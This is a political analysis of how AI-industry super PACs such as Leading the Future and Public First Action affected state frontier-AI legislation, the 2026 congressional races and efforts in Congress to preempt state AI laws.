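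Chris Larsen, an opponent, accused OpenAI of wanting to "make examples" of candidates. Leading the Future said it aimed to elect supporters of national AI rules. It also offered endorsements as rewards, and by August it had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

Leading the Future may have undercut its threat, however, by spending millions against Bores even though he had compromised on the RAISE Act. Newsday reported that the group had made clear it hadn't forgiven him. In the models, an official gives in to avoid punishment. A lawmaker who sees a colleague compromise and get punished anyway has a reason not to introduce a bill, but little reason to soften one already under way.

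### What lawmakers say

Bores warned during his campaign that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. There is little direct testimony that it did. Several legislators have described pressure that stopped or stalled their bills, but none of them attributed that pressure mainly to a super PAC.

The closest case to deterrence is Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. He abandoned a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from the industry and the White House, according to *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, PYMNTS's summary of a September 2 Politico report. In Maryland, state Senator Katie Fry Hester's bills on high-risk AI and companion chatbots stalled amid industry opposition. Virginia Delegate Michelle Maldonado told Pluribus News of "lots of coordinated effort" to block state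 bills. But the governor vetoed Maldonado's own bill on discrimination by AI systems in early 2025, months before Leading the Future existed.

Legislators who dropped a bill out of fear probably wouldn't tell a reporter, so the lack of such admissions doesn't rule out an effect. Politico's reporting suggests that the threat of spending did have an effect for a while. In late 2025, the prospect of expensive election challenges, together with threats of federal preemption, seemed capable of halting state action.

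By the following September, several lawmakers sounded much more confident. Fiefia said the landscape had "changed dramatically" and planned to revive his proposal. Hester expected a bill on children's use of chatbots to do better in 2027. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) quotes Illinois state Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's frontier AI bill, as saying "we're pretty independent," but she was responding to Trump's warning, not to a super PAC.

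On September 3, five lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree on a slower pace of development that outsiders could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) goes far beyond what the sponsors' own laws require. One of the five, Scott Wiener, was running for Congress at the time. But all five had already passed a major AI law, so they were probably among the hardest legislators in the country to frighten. Their statement is little evidence of whether the threat of spending deters a first-term member who has never sponsored an AI bill.

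### What happened to the bills

If the threat of spending had deterred lawmakers broadly, states would probably have introduced fewer AI bills in 2026, or passed fewer and weaker ones. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, cites a count of 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025 and estimates of at least 240 new ones by February 1, 2026. By June, legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to an expert quoted by Levy.

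Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier AI. Those that did had mixed results.

| State | Frontier AI legislation in 2026 | Main pressure on it |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor signed the final, weaker RAISE Act in March | Governor and industry lobbying |
| Illinois | Passed almost unanimously and became law by September | Part of the industry opposed it, but OpenAI supported it |
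| Utah | Stalled | White House |
| Massachusetts | Legislators were still considering a bill in September | Outcome not yet known |
| California | Further measures, including on audits, were advancing in September | Outcome not yet known |

Illinois is the best evidence against broad deterrence. It was the third state to pass a frontier AI law, and its law requires developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. New York, the second state, didn't go as far on this point because Bores had dropped a similar requirement. Massachusetts was considering a bill that could be even stronger than Illinois's law.

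But OpenAI came to support the Illinois bill, and Leading the Future's nonprofit endorsed it after the legislature had passed it. Because the main donors' own side accepted the law, it is a weak test of whether legislators would defy them.

Nationally, state lawmakers show some signs of caution. Tech Policy Press (2026) found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by about the middle of the year. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 38 for all of 2025, but the two counts cover different periods and may use different definitions of an AI law. Tech Policy Press suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting without greatly reducing the number of laws.

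### Other explanations for the same record

Nearly every setback for a state AI bill has an explanation that doesn't involve election spending.

Federal pressure is the explanation that best fits Utah, where progress on an AI bill stopped after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. In Florida, the House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI proposals, and its speaker said Trump wanted the federal government to be in charge. Trump's executive order had also threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funds. According to PYMNTS, the order deterred state legislatures at first but lost its effect when the Justice Department didn't sue.

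Governors can weaken or stop a bill even if the threat of spending doesn't deter its sponsors. Kathy Hochul bargained for changes to the RAISE Act. Jared Polis pressed Colorado legislators to weaken their 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and they did so in May. There is no public evidence that Hochul or Polis worried about AI money, though a governor facing reelection might have.

The effect of lobbying is the hardest to separate from the effect of threatened spending, because the same companies do both. A lobbyist doesn't need to mention a super PAC to a legislator who has read about the Bores race. However, the industry had been defeating state bills for years without a super PAC, and legislators had already turned to narrower bills after governors vetoed broader ones.

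The threat of spending might have stopped more bills if public support for AI regulation had not been growing. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the industry-funded American Innovators Network, said lawmakers became more interested in the issue as polls showed that support rising.

Comparing the sponsors of AI bills could help separate the effect of election money from that of federal pressure. If election money was the main deterrent, legislators in competitive seats or with plans for higher office should have dropped AI bills more often than colleagues from the same state and party who faced little electoral risk. Federal pressure should have affected Republicans most, whether or not their seats were safe. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it would not capture bills that legislators never drafted.

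### Scott Wiener and other sponsors who ran

State legislators who hope to win higher office have the most to lose from super PAC attacks, so they had good reason to watch what happened to sponsors of AI bills who ran for it in 2026.

| Sponsor | Race | AI money against | AI money in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | U.S. House | $8.2 million | $19.3 million | Lost the primary |
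| Micah Lasher, New York | U.S. House | None known | None known | Won |
| Scott Wiener, California | U.S. House | None known | At least $3 million | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | U.S. House | No figure | About $2 million, partly through Latino Victory Fund | Won |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah | State Senate | Leading the Future supported his opponent; no figure | No figure | Won |

Wiener was the most prominent of them after Bores. Before SB 53, he had written a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. He ran against Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat, for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up.

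The large AI contribution in the race supported Scott Wiener. On October 13, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Public First Action had given another $3 million to support him, which may have been more than Chan's campaign had raised in total. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) describes the money as a contribution to his campaign, but it went to a super PAC supporting him.

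Wiener's opponents criticized the money because of Public First's links to Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, he replied that he had earned the group's support by getting AI regulation passed before any other legislator in the country. That is true of frontier AI laws, but Illinois, for example, regulated AI in job interviews in 2019.

*Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026) reports that Chan conceded the day after the election. Within days, Wiener was calling for a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a requirement that developers be able to shut their systems down. He showed no sign at that point that the prospect of industry money was making him more careful.

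Other sponsors can't learn from his victory whether they would survive an attack, because no AI industry group is known to have attacked him. But his race suggests that an attack is far from certain. Leading the Future had more than $30 million in cash over the summer and left him alone, even though he wrote the country's first frontier AI law. The group may have seen little to gain in San Francisco, because Chan was unlikely to be friendlier to the industry. It may also have wanted to avoid another fight like the one in New York, where its ads had drawn more than twice as much AI money to the other side.

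Fiefia's race is a better test because he was running for state office, and most AI bills begin at the state level. He defeated an incumbent senator whom Leading the Future supported. Axios reported that he made AI money an issue and promised to keep working on AI policy in the Senate. But this is only one Republican primary, and without a spending figure it's impossible to say how hard the group tried to stop him.

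### How believable the threat was after November

The threat of spending was probably less credible at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. Leading the Future showed that it would spend heavily against one candidate, but it opposed no other federal candidate directly. Legislators also saw Public First and its allies defend Bores more strongly than most people had expected. Although Bores lost, the winner had co-sponsored his AI law.

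The November results further damaged the network's reputation. Stan's article on the election stated that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs had lost. That claim is hard to reconcile with the groups' success in safe seats, but the effect of a threat depends on what legislators believe, and coverage like this gave them less reason to fear the groups' spending.

Leading the Future still had just over $20 million. That would pay for two more campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores, or about forty campaigns at $500,000 each, a large sum in a state legislative race. Little-known state representatives also have much less reason to expect outside help if they are attacked. Public First spent most heavily on well-known candidates for Congress, and its $15 million conservative project was meant to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to Jenkins.

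Supporting candidates for governor may also be cheaper for the network than threatening legislators one by one, because a friendly governor can veto a bill no matter how many sponsors it has. The network spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and pledged $5 million for Byron Donalds in Florida. But Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, so even a governor whom Leading the Future helped elect might not take its side.

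## Election money and the push to override state AI laws

Since 2025, Leading the Future has wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois were intact, and the strongest federal measure against state laws was still Trump's executive order of December 2025.

### Three attempts in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have replaced state laws written specifically for AI with "essentially nothing," in the words of the Institute for Law & AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pushed for a version of it in the Senate, but on July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

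Leading the Future registered with the FEC six weeks later, so its money can't have influenced that vote. The defeat may instead have encouraged donors to set up the network.

The vote also overstates how many senators oppose preemption. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium, so even Cruz voted to remove it. By then the provision was clearly going to fail, and its supporters had little reason to go on record for it.

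Republicans tried again in November to block enforcement of state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill, a bill Congress almost always passes. Trump wanted the measure, but Republican leaders dropped it in early December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in," according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

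The executive order Trump signed on December 11 threatened the states, directed two federal agencies to look for ways to displace state rules, and asked White House advisers to draft a law for Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). No member of Congress voted on the order, so it is not evidence of how election money affects Congress.

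### What Congress considered in 2026

The proposals of 2026 offered more in return for overriding the states than the moratorium had.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement of most AI laws, for ten years in the House version | Almost none | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Addition to the defense bill | No enforcement of state AI laws | Still under negotiation | Republican leaders dropped it |
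| March 2026 | White House framework | Override of laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress had not enacted it by December |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Override of laws on AI development, for three years | Public safety frameworks for large frontier developers | Too little support for a floor vote by mid-September |
| September 2026 | Thune–Klobuchar bill | Text not yet public | Text not yet public | Talks at a standstill by late September |

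The White House framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and their power over where companies build data centers. It would not let them regulate how companies develop AI, as frontier AI laws do. The framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

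Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Like the state laws, it would require large frontier developers to publish frameworks that address catastrophic risk. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years but still let them regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

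Its effect on the three frontier AI laws is less clear. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three. Trahan's office instead said the bill would "federalize" them, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, because developers would still have to publish a safety framework, but federal officials would probably enforce that duty instead of state attorneys general. States couldn't add tougher rules until the three years ran out.

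In the Senate, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worked on a bill that Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the most likely to lead to action that year. The talks stalled over how far to go on safety. Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

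Other members wanted to start with safety. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) that would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and reports that the two pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. Representative Ted Lieu co-wrote a bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

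### How election money could reach a vote in Congress

The simplest way for AI super PACs to advance a federal override of state AI laws is to help elect candidates who already support one. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries by early July. Even if all 25 won in November, they would make up less than 6 percent of the House. They could decide a close vote, but new members rarely control which bills come to the floor.

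A network can also support sitting members before they vote. Trading money for a vote is a crime, but a super PAC may lawfully help a member whose record it likes, and the member's colleagues will notice. For example, Public First spent $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in his 2026 primary. He was one of 99 senators who had voted against the moratorium, so that vote alone can't explain why the group picked him.

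The threat of hostile spending influences wavering members of Congress. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that has just spent heavily on an election, and "may be afraid of making them angry." Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, went further, saying the money would "absolutely" influence what Congress decides about AI. Vandewalker's claim is easier to defend because lawmakers can listen to the industry without voting its way.

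Finally, a group can run issue ads while a bill is pending, even if the next election is a year away. This is the only one of the four routes that lets a donor target a particular bill in a particular week.

### The issue ads on each side

Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, announced a $10 million campaign for a "uniform" national AI policy in November 2025, while Republicans were trying to add a measure preempting state AI laws to the defense bill. The ads were aimed at Congress, though it is unclear which members they targeted. Republican leaders gave up on the measure within weeks. That was a poor result for $10 million, although the campaign may have been planned with later bills in mind.

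The network also appealed to fears of falling behind China. QuitGPT, which campaigns against Leading the Future, cites a Wired report that the super PAC paid TikTok influencers to warn about an AI race with China. Viewers may not connect such videos with preemption, but the argument supports the industry's case for a single set of rules.

Public First Action's ad about Representative Josh Gottheimer asked him to support AI safeguards rather than to protect state laws. That is probably the better message, since "safeguards" needs far less explanation than preemption. The group addressed preemption more directly in its Florida ads for Byron Donalds, who seemed to oppose it. Leading the Future also supported Donalds, so at least one of the two networks must have misjudged him or backed him for another reason.

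No public total exists for what Public First spent on this kind of advertising. Each side also had allies with their own budgets. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block*, Forbes put the wider lobbying fight over state AI laws at $150 million in late 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose funders include donors focused on AI safety, was one of the dominant groups on the states' side. Stan lists a newer group, Innovation Council Action, on the industry side. Issue ads were therefore only part of the pressure on Congress, and nobody has separated their effect from that of ordinary lobbying.

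### What supported candidates said about state laws

If the money bought positions, candidates should express views similar to those of the network that helped them. The table lists House candidates from the early primaries, with spending as reported in March or April. The positions come from The Texas Tribune, except those of Bean and Sell, which Fox News reported.

| Candidate | Network | Spending | Position on AI |
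|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | Leading the Future | More than $1 million | Against a patchwork of state rules |
| Tom Sell, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Against a patchwork of state rules |
| Jessica Steinmann, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Fewer regulations, to stay ahead of China |
| Jace Yarbrough, Republican, Texas | Leading the Future | Almost $130,000 | More investment and energy for AI |
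| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Public First | Almost $480,000 | Export controls on chips, better security at AI labs |
| Alex Mealer, Republican, Texas | Public First | $234,000 | Uniform national rules, based on Trump's framework |
| Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Public First | Close to $150,000 | A federal framework that leaves state laws in force |

Only four of the seven candidates had a reported position on state AI laws. Three agreed with the network that paid for their ads. Public First supported the fourth, Mealer, whose position was closer to Leading the Future's. The other three candidates talked about China, energy or chips, from which a donor could infer something about their sympathies but not how they would vote on preemption.

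The networks would produce agreement like this if they simply chose people who already shared their views. Tiffany Muller, who heads the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told the Tribune that AI super PACs are "following signals." That suggests a less obvious kind of influence, in which a candidate who knows that a super PAC is looking for allies could add a page about AI and China to a campaign website and hope the group notices. The position would then look sincere because it came before the money, even though the prospect of money produced it.

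### Telling a bought vote from an existing ally

To measure influence on votes, a researcher needs to know what members thought before they received help, and what similar members did without any. Suppose a network helps 40 members. Before the spending, 32 of them support preemption, and afterward 34 vote for it. The network could boast that 85 percent of its members voted its way, but at most two of them changed their minds in its favor if nobody moved the other way. Now suppose that among 40 similar members who got no help, support also rose, from 30 to 31. The estimated effect of the money is

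(34 − 32) − (31 − 30) = 1 vote

One vote can matter a great deal in a closely divided chamber, but it is far fewer than 34. The calculation would also miss candidates who changed their position early to attract the money, since they would count as existing supporters.

Nobody can do this calculation for the AI networks yet. The Senate's only direct vote on the moratorium came before the networks existed, and many of the candidates they helped were running for open seats and won't be sworn in until January 2027. The cosponsors of the Great American AI Act are too few to substitute for a vote, and cosponsoring a compromise doesn't show which half of it a member wanted. Besides Obernolte and Trahan, Your AI Reference lists two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters.

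The best-documented changes of position probably owe more to the two failed attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 than to money from either side. Those defeats gave supporters of preemption good reason to think that Congress would not pass it without federal safeguards attached. Obernolte supported the moratorium in 2025 and a year later backed new duties for AI companies. Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, accepted a temporary override of state laws. Leading the Future spent heavily during that year, yet the main House proposal became less favorable to the industry, which is hard to explain simply as industry money buying votes.

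Still, without the money, Democrats might have demanded more from Obernolte or refused to negotiate, but there is no published evidence that they would have.

### What the Democratic victory changes

Republican leaders had planned to make preemption central to any AI law. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do." In January, Republicans will lose control of both chambers. That hurts Leading the Future, which put half of its federal spending into supporting Republicans. New Republican members who are indebted to the network will be in the minority and have less power to help it.

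It also hurts Public First's Republican strategy, though less. The new majority includes Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel and Abdul El-Sayed. Before the election, Curi listed all three among the candidates who could form a more vocal safety bloc in Congress.

Democrats can now block preemption, but they can't easily pass a law of their own. In a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Democrats would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and two thirds of the House.

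A veto is a real possibility. In September Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate."

If the parties deadlock, state laws stay in force, which is the election's most important consequence for both camps. Safety-aligned groups can accept a deadlock, particularly as New York's law takes effect on January 1. Industry-backed groups need Congress to act, and they have more to override with each new state law. Their one consolation is that Democrats who want federal safeguards now need something to offer Republicans, and preempting state laws is the obvious concession.

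### Whether a compromise has support

A deal that pairs preemption of state AI laws with federal safety duties suits both networks in theory. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC that Congress should act "now and urgently," and Public First's Brad Carson accepts preemption if the federal rules are comprehensive. The Institute for Law & AI called the Great American AI Act a compromise and said Congress should not pass it as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

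Democrats in Congress are divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft within a week of its release. But in September Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington said she would oppose preemption if the federal standard were too weak, and asked for independent testing. Her position leaves room for a deal with stronger federal rules than those in the June draft.

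Democrats probably want more in return for overriding state AI laws than they did before the election. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In a letter that doesn't mention state laws, Hickenlooper asked for a plan on the new leader's first day, including outside evaluation, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

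These demands resemble Anthropic's July call for governments to verify developers' safety claims, but the resemblance doesn't show that the company's gifts to Public First led to them. Van Hollen attributed the demands to a run of cyber disruptions and AI hacking incidents, and Democrats also had an electoral reason to make them. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

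A compromise therefore has supporters in both parties and both networks, but no known majority. Republicans would have to accept binding duties that Trump opposes, and Democrats would have to give up existing state laws in exchange for federal enforcement by his administration. The Democrats' concession may be the larger problem, because federal duties would protect nobody if the agency in charge didn't enforce them.

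### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Senate Democrats spent late November debating how to set AI rules quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper favored a Senate committee devoted to AI, and Van Hollen favored a joint committee of both chambers. Either committee would give the networks a short list of members worth courting or opposing.

Neither network appears to have changed its stated aims or announced a budget or a list of targets for 2028. Such announcements would be an unreliable guide to actual spending. In July, Carson told CNBC that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but its super PACs reported direct spending in only 14 federal races.

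ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that a Democratic group began work in November on how the party should answer voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election. If AI becomes a major subject in that campaign, super PACs will find it harder to run ads about other subjects. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would buy little in a presidential race, but it could pay for a dozen or more House primaries in the spring of 2028, and members of Congress will know that when they vote on preemption in 2027.
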